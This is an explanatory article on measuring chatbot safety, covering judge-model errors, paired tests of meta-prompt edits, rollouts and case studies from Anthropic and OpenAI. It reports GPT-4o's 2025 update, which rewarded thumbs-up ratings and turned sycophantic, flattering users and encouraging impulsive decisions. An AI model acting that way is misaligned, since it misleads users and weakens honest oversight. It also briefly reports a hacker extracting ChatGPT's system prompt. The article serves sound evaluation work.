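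To estimate them, people have to label a sample of the same conversations without seeing the judge's labels. The sample must include conversations that the judge passed, because those contain the defects it missed. Finding these defects is slow. In the pharmacy's test, seven of the 940 conversations that the judge passed had defects, so a reader would go through about 134 to find one. The pharmacy also can't safely use another product's figures, because a judge that recognises threats well may be poor at recognising doses.

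As with a block list, most flags are wrong when real defects are rare. If only 0.1% of the pharmacy's conversations contained a defect, this judge would still flag about 2.1% of all conversations, so a person should read every flagged one. If the judge flagged less than 2%, the formula would give a negative rate, which would mean that chance had affected the result or that the judge's specificity was higher than the pharmacy thought.

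The measured amount of harm isn't necessarily a lower bound. In the pharmacy's example, the reported rate is higher than the true one. Treating the measurement as a lower bound is still cautious, and Magooda and colleagues advise doing so because overlooking harmful text is probably worse than flagging harmless text.

### When a test finds no defects

Suppose the pharmacy improves its meta prompt, runs 1,000 new conversations and finds no defects. If the true defect rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of finding none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.3% and n at 1,000, this is about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out rates above about 0.3% but not lower ones. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.1% would show no defects in this test more than a third of the time.

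If n tests turn up no defects, the upper limit on the defect rate is about 3/n. That is 3% after 100 tests and 0.03% after 10,000. The limit is higher if the judge misses some defects. For example, if the judge catches only 85% of them, the limit after 1,000 tests with no defects found is about 0.35% instead of 0.3%.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported testing its models on 300 harmful requests about elections, such as for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as for help with campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600. By the same reasoning, its true failure rate on harmful requests like these could still be as high as 1%.

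A defect rate describes only the measurement set. Magooda and colleagues stress that a rate of 0% means only that the system passed the tests it was given. A limit of 0.3% for the pharmacy applies to conversations in which customers ask about doses. If 100 of the pharmacy's 10,000 daily conversations are about doses and resemble the tests, the limit corresponds to about one bad answer every three days. Customers who ask in ways the templates do not cover could get bad answers more often.

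Templates also make tests less independent than they look. If the 1,000 conversations come from 20 templates with 50 sets of details each, and the chatbot treats all versions of a template alike, the pharmacy has in effect run 20 tests, and the upper limit is about 14%. Most cases fall between 20 tests and 1,000 independent ones, and a provider usually learns more from adding new templates than from adding new names and topics to old ones.

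### Whether the test measures the right thing

A larger test reduces the effect of chance but cannot fix a poor definition of a bad output. Magooda and colleagues warn that nothing in the software reveals a badly made measurement set. Even with a bad set, the conversations run, the judge labels them, and the resulting percentage looks precise.

The definition of a bad output can change the measured rate by a factor of two. In October 2026, the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published a test of how chatbots and AI search tools answered voters' questions before the midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong about a stated fact, but only 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The first rate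 is more useful to a provider that wants accurate answers, and the second to one that mainly wants to keep people from losing their vote.

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, recommend breaking broad concepts into parts that different methods can measure. One part of "misinformation", for instance, is whether a statement is false, which a judge model can check against sources. Others are whether people believe it, which requires a study with people, and how it spreads, which requires a study of the wider system in which it circulates.

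A provider could save work by using a public benchmark, a ready-made set of test questions with a scoring method. Wallach's team looked for one, but many lacked clear definitions or combined different problems under a general label such as "bias" or "toxicity". Adapting them to Bing Chat was often no easier than starting from scratch. The team also needed results that colleagues in other departments could understand and act on.

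People at other organisations had similar trouble. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) reports interviews with 12 people whose work included measuring how language models stereotype or demean social groups. Eleven questioned whether public tools measured what they were supposed to, citing mislabelled examples and conflicting definitions. Eleven also said the tools did not fit their products closely enough. For example, some datasets were too general for a customer service chat, and others labelled hate speech without recording which group it targeted.

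Six of the 12 interviewees worried that a model might have seen a public benchmark during training, which would inflate its score. Some used public benchmarks only as inspiration for private ones. One person said that companies also built new tests because of competitive pressure to develop their own tools. Twelve interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and the research took place partly during an internship at Microsoft Research, which had already decided to build its own tests. But the complaints are specific enough that a provider can check whether they apply before adopting a benchmark.

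A simulated user can also make a test unrealistic. It may write longer and more polite messages than a worried parent would, or give up sooner. Magooda and colleagues point out that it may also fail to reproduce how some groups write, so the test would underestimate harm to them. The researchers who ran the voting test asked some of their questions in both Spanish and English, which revealed a difference that an English-only test would have missed. They got a refusal, an error or no answer for 32% of the Spanish questions, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

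The same researchers took their questions word for word from popular searches in Google's autocomplete feature rather than inventing them. The pharmacy could similarly base its templates on real customer questions, with names and other personal details removed. This works less well for rare dangers, because there may be no real examples yet.

Weidinger and colleagues compare the situation to medicine, where some side effects appear only after doctors prescribe a drug to many people. Health authorities collect reports of these effects and use them to improve later trials. A provider can use complaints similarly by adding each confirmed failure and variations on it to the measurement set. The new set will be harder, so readers can compare defect rates over time only if the provider also reports the rate on the old questions.

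### Testing the product and not the bare model

Testers usually send questions through the developer interface, or API, which lets software send requests directly to a model. This is faster than typing into a chat window and easier to repeat. But customers use the finished product, whose meta prompt, filters, search and settings may differ.

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues compared the chat websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with their developer interfaces by putting the same questions to both at nearly the same time. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks, repeated every question five times and opened a new chat for each. Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the developer interface, and the answers were slightly more consistent between runs.

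Some gaps are much larger than the average. One benchmark presented personal disputes in two versions with the moral roles reversed, and counted how often the model sided with the writer in both. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding this kind of flattery was 28.4 points higher through the developer interface than on the website. A provider that tested only the bare model would have greatly underestimated the problem on the website.

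Wang and colleagues tried to close the gap between chat products and developer requests for five systems by adding each chat product's meta prompt to the requests, using versions that had circulated publicly. The average gap, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The experiment cannot identify the cause, because these versions may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies don't reveal whether both routes lead to exactly the same model. A provider has less need to identify the cause, because it can send its measurement set through its own product.

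Testers also cannot correct scores from the developer interface by subtracting a standard amount, because the difference from the product varies by model. In Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and other harmful behaviour through the developer interface as in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT product also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way. OpenAI had described the developer versions in this study as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT.

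The voting test led to a public dispute over this point. Gardner reported that Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported Anthropic's response that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web interface.

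Anthropic's explanation is plausible in principle. The company's April post describes several safeguards on Claude.ai, including a meta prompt with instructions on political neutrality and a banner that directs American voters to a nonpartisan information service. Claude can also look up current information when web search is on. In a test with more than 600 versions of questions about the midterms, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. Without search, a model relies on its training data, which may contain the deadlines for an earlier election.

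But if the results on the website were similar, missing safeguards explain little of the error rate. To settle this, someone would need to run the same questions through both routes on the same day and publish the two rates separately. They would also have to decide how to count a wrong deadline that appears below a banner linking to the right one, since the answer is still wrong but fewer voters may act on it.

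Anthropic's perfect score for Opus 4.7 is consistent with the nonprofit's findings. The 600 requests tested whether Claude refuses to help with election abuse and agrees to help with legitimate work, and a model can do both while giving the wrong registration deadline. The search test measured how often Claude looked for current information, not whether its answers were correct.

A similar argument arose in 2024 after journalists tested election answers from several models through developer interfaces. A Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers and not what the public would use, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. The journalists acknowledged that chatbots might perform differently, but replied that developers build apps and websites on these interfaces, so voters may use the models without knowing it. The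 results were weak evidence about Meta's own chatbot, but they were relevant to any company that built a voting guide on Llama 2 without adding safeguards.

The same confusion affects research on medical advice. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) notes that most studies use developer interfaces because copying answers out of a chat window takes too long, yet people often treat the results as if they described the chatbot that patients use.

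To test the product, the pharmacy sends the simulated customers through the chat on its own website, with the current meta prompt, block list and retrieved documents in place. It should record the date and model version with each result, and repeat the test even when it has changed nothing itself. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same developer endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

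## How a new meta prompt is tested before release

The pharmacy wants to replace the vague line in its meta prompt, "Be careful with medical questions", with the precise rule about doses. Under the old prompt, the judge model flagged 60 of 1,000 simulated conversations, a defect rate of 6.0%. To find out whether the precise rule lowers that rate, the pharmacy has to test both prompts on the same measurement set and keep everything else the same. It also has to check whether customers who ask about stock or opening hours still get answers.

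### Keeping everything else the same

Kirgis and colleagues saw a model's behaviour reverse between two tests two months apart, but behaviour may also change within a day. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all the tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change in the service, but chance could also explain the result, because a model may write a different function each time.

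A pharmacy that tested the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Thursday might credit its rule with an improvement that had another cause. It should run both prompts on the same day, alternating between them, even if it already has a figure for the old one. Both tests should also use the same model version, filters, block list, retrieved documents and temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a less probable token.

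Less obvious settings, such as computing resources, matter too. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers gave the same Claude model the same programming tasks and varied only the computing resources. Scores differed by six percentage points between the setups with the most and the least resources. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below three points unless the setups match. The pharmacy's chatbot doesn't compile large programs, so it is probably less sensitive to these differences. But if its stock lookup times out during one of the two runs, the judge may count the resulting apology as a bad reply.

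With a simulated user, the two versions of a conversation start from the same template and details but diverge after the chatbot's first reply, because the simulated parent responds to it. The pharmacy could avoid this by replaying a fixed set of customer messages, but that is usually less realistic because the parent might answer a question the chatbot never asked.

Some teams have automated these comparisons. Kasper (2026), in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, describes how the team behind Microsoft's code editor tests edits to the meta prompt of its programming agent. When a reviewer adds a label to a proposed edit, software builds that version of the product, runs it through a benchmark and posts a link to the results next to the edit. In the team's own benchmark, each task runs in a reproducible workspace. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated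 software* (2026) similarly recommends running a fixed set of tests whenever the prompt, the model or the document search changes. The tests check for new factual errors or weaker refusals but allow the wording of replies to vary.

### Counting the conversations that changed

Suppose the pharmacy runs all 1,000 conversations under both prompts and the judge labels every one.

| | Defect under the new prompt | Acceptable under the new prompt | Total |
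|---|---|---|---|
| Defect under the old prompt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Acceptable under the old prompt | 12 | 928 | 940 |
| Total | 42 | 958 | 1,000 |

The defect rate falls from 6.0% to 4.2%. To judge whether the drop could be chance, the pharmacy can ignore the 958 conversations whose label stayed the same and look at the 42 that changed. If the two prompts were equally good, each of these would be as likely to get better as worse, so we would expect about 21 of each, but 30 got better and 12 got worse.

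McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same items, turns this into a number. With b for the conversations that failed only under the old prompt and c for those that failed only under the new one,

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) ≈ 7.7

If the prompts were equally good, a value this high would occur in about 0.6% of tests, well below the usual 5% threshold. The 95% margin of error around the fall of 1.8 points, with n for the number of conversations, is

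1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n ≈ 1.3 points

so the true fall is probably between 0.5 and 3.1 points.

Now suppose the pharmacy kept only the two totals and treated them as results from unrelated sets of conversations. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives

z = (0.060 − 0.042) / √(0.060 × 0.940 / 1,000 + 0.042 × 0.958 / 1,000) ≈ 1.8

which misses the 1.96 needed at the 5% level. The same replies that gave clear evidence of an improvement now look inconclusive.

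Pairing helps because some conversations are hard under any prompt, such as one in which a parent insists that there is no time to call anyone. With two separate samples, one prompt might do worse only because it happened to get more of these parents. When both prompts face the same ones, this source of chance largely cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses this as

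variance of the difference = variance(old) + variance(new) − 2 × covariance(old, new)

where the covariance is large if the two prompts tend to fail on the same conversations. In the pharmacy's test, the correlation between the two sets of labels is about 0.58, and pairing cuts the variance by more than half. With separate samples, the pharmacy would need about 2,300 conversations per prompt to get an equally precise result.

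This is a typical gain. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that, across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, the standard unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Two versions of a prompt on the same model may fail on the same conversations even more often than two different models do. But an edit that fixed some failures and caused just as many elsewhere would lower the correlation between the two versions' results, and pairing would help less.

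Someone should also read the 12 conversations that only the new prompt failed. If most were about vitamin D, for example, the pharmacy could fix the problem by adding a sentence to the prompt.

### Repeated runs and related conversations

Because the software draws each token at random, some labels would change even if the pharmacy ran the old prompt twice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 runs of programming agents and found that a score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which attempt was used. The paper warns that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

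McNemar's test allows for this randomness, but running each conversation several times reduces it. Miller attributes the variance of a score to the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers. Repetition reduces only the variance from the answers. In his example, two runs per question reduce the total variance by a third and four runs reduce it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two-thirds. After a handful of runs, the pharmacy gains more from writing new conversations than from repeating the existing ones.

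With five runs per prompt, one conversation might produce three failures under the old prompt and one under the new. The pharmacy then averages the differences in failure rate over its 1,000 conversations. It can't treat the 5,000 runs under each prompt as independent tests, because five runs of the same conversation have a lot in common.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero as a simpler way to remove the randomness, so the pharmacy should test at the temperature it uses for customers. A chatbot that gives a dose in 40% of its replies to a certain question at that temperature might never give one at zero. The test would then record a perfect result, even though customers would still get a dose in 40% of replies to that question.

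Repeating a test also shows how a chatbot treats a customer who asks more than once. A parent who wants a figure and gets a phone number instead may well try three times. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts but succeeds in all three of three attempts only 42% of the time.

As in a single test, conversations from the same template are not independent in a comparison. Suppose the pharmacy used 20 templates, and all 30 improvements came from one template while all 12 new failures came from another. Miller's formula for related questions accounts for this by adding the differences within each template before squaring them. In this extreme case, the margin of error grows from 1.3 points to 6.3, and the results are no longer evidence of an overall improvement. In real tests that Miller examined, this correction made the standard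 error up to three times as large.

### How many conversations a test needs

Before running a test, a provider should work out whether it is large enough to detect the change it cares about. The number of paired conversations needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired difference / (smallest change worth detecting)²

The value 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For the pharmacy's fall of 1.8 points, the formula gives about 1,010 conversations, so the pharmacy's test was barely large enough. The pharmacy would have had to estimate the variance from an earlier comparison, because it could not know in advance how many labels would change.

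Small changes take many tasks to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Suppose a provider wants to know whether an edit has lowered the share of tasks that its agent completes from 70% to 67%. It needs about 3,760 tasks for each prompt if it tests the two prompts on separate samples, or about 1,880 if it tests both on the same tasks and the results have a correlation of 0.5. Miller gets a lower figure of 969 for a three-point difference, but his example assumes no randomness in the answers and uses fractional scores, which carry more information than a pass or a fail.

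Standard sample-size calculators can lead a team to use too few test questions. Kotawala tried five and found that three give about half the correct number if the user adjusts their output for pairing in the obvious way. In one example, this adjustment gave 515 questions when the correct answer was 1,028. A team that used 515 would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

Some published advice is to use much smaller tests. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) suggests a set of 50 to 200 cases to run after every change, and Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks a good start for a new agent, since early edits often have large effects. Such sets are useful for catching disasters, but if labels changed as often as they did in the pharmacy's test, 200 conversations would reliably reveal only differences of about four points or more. A team can run the small set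 after each edit and the large one before release.

### What the new prompt makes worse

Commey's experiment shows why a single score is not enough. He tested small open models from Meta and Alibaba with five versions of a prompt on three kinds of task, with 30 cases each. When one version added generic rules to the user's message, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 passed 22 of the 30 cases that involved extracting details in a strict data format, up from 4. But on questions it had to answer from supplied documents with citations, its passes fell from 26 to 9. An average over the two tasks would have shown almost no change.

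Commey wrote the prompts and tests himself, the models are small, and the checks on the document task covered only citation marks and expected words. Some of his smaller differences, such as a fall from 19 to 16, could easily be chance, but a fall from 26 to 9 is too large for that.

A safety edit needs separate measurements of harmful replies, over-refusal and how well the chatbot does ordinary tasks. Anthropic warns that testing only the cases where a behaviour should occur leads to optimizing for only those cases.

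To check for over-refusal and test ordinary work, the pharmacy could give the chatbot 1,000 real questions about stock, prices and opening hours under each prompt. Suppose it answers 960 well under the old prompt and 952 under the new, with 20 answered well only under the old prompt and 12 only under the new. The pharmacy could not conclude that the new rule had no effect on helpfulness, even though McNemar's statistic is 2.0, far from significant. The 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.3 percentage points to a loss of 1.9. If customers ask 9,900 such questions a day, a loss of 1.9 points would mean about 190 more poor answers daily.

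To avoid this mistake, a team can decide before the test how much helpfulness it is willing to lose and release the prompt only if the whole interval lies within that limit. Medical researchers use the same method, called a non-inferiority test, to check that a cheaper or safer drug is not much less effective than the existing one. The pharmacy's new prompt passes with a limit of two points but not yet with a limit of one. To have an 80% chance of passing with the one-point limit, the pharmacy would need about 2,500 questions, even if the rule didn't reduce helpfulness.

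The limit should depend on what the pharmacy gains. If 100 customers a day ask about doses and behave like the simulated ones, a fall of 1.8 points prevents about two bad answers a day. With the measured loss of 0.8 points, about 80 customers a day would no longer get a good answer about stock or opening hours. The pharmacy may accept this, since a wrong dose can injure a child, while a customer who is wrongly refused only has to make a phone call. But it should at least look for wording that makes the chatbot refuse fewer stock questions.

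### Tuning to the test and changes in style

Developers rarely get a prompt right the first time. Suppose a developer at the pharmacy tries ten versions, none of them truly better than the old prompt, and tests each on the same 1,000 conversations. If the tests were independent, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one version would look significantly better, and the developer would naturally pick that one.

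The developer may also go wrong more directly, by reading the failures and adding a sentence about ibuprofen for six-year-olds because that conversation keeps failing. The score improves, but the added sentence doesn't help a parent who asks about paracetamol for a toddler. To detect this, the pharmacy can set aside some of its templates, write the prompt without looking at them, and use them only for the final test. It has to set aside whole templates, not single conversations. Once the developer has read the failures from the final test, the next edit has to be tested on new templates.

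A new prompt can also change how often the judge makes mistakes. About 19 of the old prompt's 60 flags were probably false alarms. Perhaps the judge was flagging long, chatty replies that discuss medicines without stating a dose. The new rule makes the chatbot give a short sentence and a phone number, which the judge may almost never flag by mistake. In that case, the drop of 18 flags could be due entirely to fewer false alarms, with as many real defects as before.

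A correction that assumes the same error rates for both prompts cannot reveal this. The pharmacy can have people read both versions of the 42 conversations whose label changed, which is only 84 transcripts, without telling them which prompt produced each one. The readers should also check a sample of the conversations that passed under both prompts, in case the judge misses a kind of defect that only the new style produces.

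### Removing one line at a time

Comparing two whole prompts shows whether the new one is better but not which line made the difference. To find that line, developers can use ablation, in which they remove one line, rerun the tests and compare the results with the full prompt's. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used ablations to find the lines behind an incident with its chatbot Grok, but a team can also run them routinely before a release.

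To ablate a 30-line prompt on a set of 1,000 conversations, the pharmacy needs to run 31,000 conversations, including those for the full prompt. With 30 comparisons, one or two lines will also seem to matter by chance at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that corrects for this with methods such as Holm's. Holm's method ranks the results from strongest to weakest and requires the strongest to meet a threshold of 5% divided by the number of comparisons. The threshold loosens a little for each later result, and the method stops at the first one that fails. The library applies the correction to every comparison the team ran, not only the ones the team wants to report.

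Removing one line at a time can also hide the effect of lines that overlap. If two lines both forbid giving doses, removing either one changes little because the other still applies. A developer who then deleted both as useless would bring the problem back. A line may also look useless because the tests never call for it. The pharmacy's instruction to send people to the emergency services after an overdose will have no measurable effect if no test involves an overdose.

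### The length limit in Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, an edit to the prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, passed its tests and still did damage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the incident, which is the best-documented example of this kind of failure.

Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, which helped it with hard problems but used more tokens. A few weeks before releasing the model, the team began adapting Claude Code to it. Among other changes, they added an instruction to the meta prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final replies to 100 words unless the task required more detail. They tested the edit internally for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations they ran. They released the edit with the model on 16 April.

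By then, users had been complaining about Claude Code for over a month because of two other changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, and reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March, it had also introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which it fixed on 10 April. Because each change affected different users at different times, the problems looked like a general, inconsistent decline, and at first the company had trouble telling the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

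During the investigation, the team ran ablations on the meta prompt with a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the length limit in the 20 April release, four days after shipping it. The company believes the limit hurt code quality in combination with other edits to the prompt.

Anthropic did not publish the starting score or the number of tasks, so outsiders can't calculate how likely a drop this large was to occur by chance. If the figure means three percentage points, the drop is no larger than the differences that Anthropic's engineers advise readers to distrust when setups don't match. A team that runs many evaluations should also expect a score to fall occasionally. But the drop appeared for two models, and the instruction plausibly caused it, since a model limited to 25 words between steps has less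 room to work through a problem. Removing the line also took little effort, and a team can reasonably withdraw an edit on much weaker evidence than it would need to release one.

The weeks of testing failed because the evaluations did not cover what the edit damaged, so running them for longer would not have helped. The edit was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, but its limit also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

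Anthropic announced new rules for such changes:

- Every edit to Claude Code's meta prompt goes through a broad set of evaluations for each model.
- The team continues to run ablations to understand what each line does.
- New tools make edits to the prompt easier to review and audit.
- An edit meant for one model applies only to that model.
- A change that might make the agent less capable also needs a "soak period", in which it runs for a while before wider release, more evaluations and a gradual rollout.
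- More employees use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.

Staff who use an experimental version may never see a problem in the public one, and the last rule addresses this weakness of internal testing.

These rules reduce the risk but don't remove it. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, published in July, Willison (2026) asked whether the team could be completely confident that an edit to the meta prompt had improved the output. Cat Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence." She said the team starts with tests of whether Claude completes programming tasks correctly, and is adding tests for behaviour that irritates users, such as telling them it is time to go to sleep.

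By then, the team had made a much larger edit, removing over 80% of Claude Code's meta prompt for its newest models without a measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Many of the old lines had compensated for earlier models' poorer judgement, and some contradicted what users asked for. Older models kept the full prompt. Willison also quotes OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6, in which the company reports that leaner meta prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% in a sample of its own coding-agent tests.

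Other providers should be careful about applying this to safety rules. Coding evaluations can show that a line about code comments is unnecessary, but they rarely include a parent's question about ibuprofen doses. Before deleting a rule about doses, a provider needs tests in which the rule could affect the answer.

### From a few customers to all of them

Real customers will do things that even the best measurement set doesn't contain, so Microsoft's experimentation team considers online tests essential. In a gradual rollout, the provider gives the new prompt to a small share of users, compares them with similar users who still have the old one, and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. The provider should assign each customer, rather than each request, to one of the prompts, or the rules might change in the middle of a conversation.

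A small rollout can detect common problems quickly but not rare ones. If the pharmacy starts with 5% of its 10,000 daily conversations, 500 a day use the new prompt. If the new rule doubled the chatbot's normal refusal rate of 3% of requests, the pharmacy would see about 60 refusals in two days instead of the expected 30, which is hard to miss. But only about five of the 500 daily conversations would concern doses. Even if 4.2% of those went wrong, as in the simulation, the pharmacy would get one bad answer about every five days and might not notice it. The pharmacy therefore has to rely on the simulated conversations for evidence about doses and use the rollout mainly to see how the rule affects everyone else.

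According to VS Code (2026), the team behind Microsoft's code editor worked with OpenAI to make an agent based on GPT-5.5 search less before it started to edit code. One new prompt added a short reminder, and the other reorganised the instructions at greater length. Both looked promising in offline tests, so the team compared them with the existing prompt on live traffic. For two weeks, each of the three prompts received a quarter of the agent's traffic, and the remaining quarter stayed on the existing prompt outside the comparison.

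| Change from the existing prompt | Short reminder | Longer reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time to first edit | −2.9% (p = 0.03) | −5.7% (p < 0.001) |
| Time to first edit in the slowest 5% of requests | −1.9% (p = 0.19) | −9.3% (p < 0.001) |
| Tool calls per request | −3.2% (p = 0.009) | −8.5% (p < 0.001) |
| Share of the agent's code still in place after ten minutes | −0.37 points (p = 0.07) | −0.41 points (p = 0.049) |
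| Share of the agent's code that survived until the user saved a version | −0.41 points (p = 0.32) | +0.57 points (p = 0.15) |

Here p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the prompts were equally good. The longer prompt was clearly faster, but users deleted or rewrote slightly more of the code generated with it within ten minutes. The team treated this as a real but small drawback and made the longer prompt the default.

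That was probably a sensible decision for a code editor, but the statistics are less reassuring than they look. The team compared seven measures for each of two prompts, and after a correction for 14 comparisons, the loss of 0.41 points could be due to chance. But such corrections reduce false findings of harm as well as benefit, so they also make a real loss easier to miss. The loss with the short reminder was similar, which makes chance a little less likely, although both figures depend on the same comparison group. The p-value implies a 95% interval from almost zero to about 0.8 points. The prompt would have passed if the team had set a limit of one point beforehand, but not if the limit had been half a point.

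What a provider monitors during the rollout matters as much as how many users it includes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a retrained version of GPT-4o that turned out to flatter users. It used offline evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations, and a live comparison with a small number of users. The offline results were good, and the users in the live comparison seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery and went ahead with the release. Thumbs-up ratings are a poor way to detect flattery, because people often enjoy being flattered. The pharmacy has the same problem, because a parent who gets a dose at once will probably rate the chat more highly than one who gets a phone number.

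OpenAI afterwards decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when its metrics were good, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. Both measures would work for a meta prompt too. For the pharmacy, it might be enough to have a pharmacist try the new chatbot for an hour, with the authority to stop the release.

The pharmacy should also decide in advance what will make it go back to the old prompt, for example a refusal rate above 5% over 1,000 conversations, or a single confirmed reply with a dangerous dose. If the team checks the figures every day and stops as soon as a difference seems significant, its false alarm rate will be higher than the significance test's nominal 5%. That is acceptable when deciding whether to go back, because going back does little harm, but not when deciding whether to declare the new prompt a success.

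A provider can easily go back to an old meta prompt only if it has kept that prompt, along with the model version and settings it was tested with, and can switch to it without building a new release. It should then check that the switch worked. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one Reddit user reported that the instructions to be brief were still in Claude Code's meta prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user may have had an older version or seen a different line about brevity. A provider can settle such questions by recording the version of the meta prompt with every request.

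## What quick changes fixed in live products and what needed retraining

Restoring an old meta prompt solves a problem only if the newer prompt caused it. If the cause is in the model's weights, editing the prompt can make the behaviour rarer, but the model keeps the tendency. The two causes are easy to confuse during an incident. When ChatGPT began to flatter its users in April 2025, an OpenAI employee blamed the meta prompt, but the company later traced the problem to training.

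### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI regularly updates the models in ChatGPT by training them further. After one such update, GPT-4o became sycophantic, favouring answers that would please users over honest ones. According to OpenAI's longer account of the episode, it flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The dates below come from that account and from a post by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, which The Decoder (2025) reported.

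| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | All users have it |
| Sunday 27 April, late at night | OpenAI edits the meta prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version of the model |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the previous version back, and Altman promises it to paying users later that day |
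| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer account |

The rollback required no retraining, because OpenAI still had the earlier version's weights. But it took about 24 hours, since the company wanted to keep the service stable, and it undid whatever the update had improved. The edit to the meta prompt was faster and gave users some protection in the meantime.

OpenAI did not announce what it had edited. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its meta prompt both before and after the change. Willison (2025) compared the two texts in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt instructed the model to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", while the new one instructed it to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

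Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Willison also attributed the problem to the old wording at first, then added a correction. OpenAI had since said that the phrase about the user's vibe was not the cause, and other people reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. If so, the phrase alone can't explain a sudden change in late April. The antidote's success doesn't identify the cause either, because an instruction against flattery can counteract flattery from any source.

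OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the same week as the rollback. The company wrote that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback when it trained the model. According to its longer account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals are scores used in reinforcement learning to determine which kinds of reply the model learns to produce more often. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It called this an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

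Neither account gives a figure for the effect of the meta prompt edit. OpenAI wrote only that it made the edit to mitigate "much of the negative impact quickly". Within a day it was also replacing the model, so a drop in complaints would not show which change had helped. The effect may have been modest. The career chatbot that Nepal and colleagues studied also ran on GPT-4o, and it praised people in half of its turns despite an instruction not to flatter them. That instruction was worded differently, though, and the chatbot may have used another version of the model.

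Before the release, OpenAI trusted a small live comparison that relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward signal used the same kind of feedback and had taught the model to earn approval, so the model's good result in the comparison was weak evidence that it had improved.

The other checks focused on different problems. OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and some expert testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this research was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had no measure of how often the model was sycophantic, although the company's Model Spec has an entire section against sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to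 Fortune.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. In 2026 it also described a way to look for faults that nobody thought to test for. Judge models search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsens, then check whether the chatbot did something wrong. This should help with replies that annoy or upset people, but it seems less suited to flattery, which often improves the user's mood.

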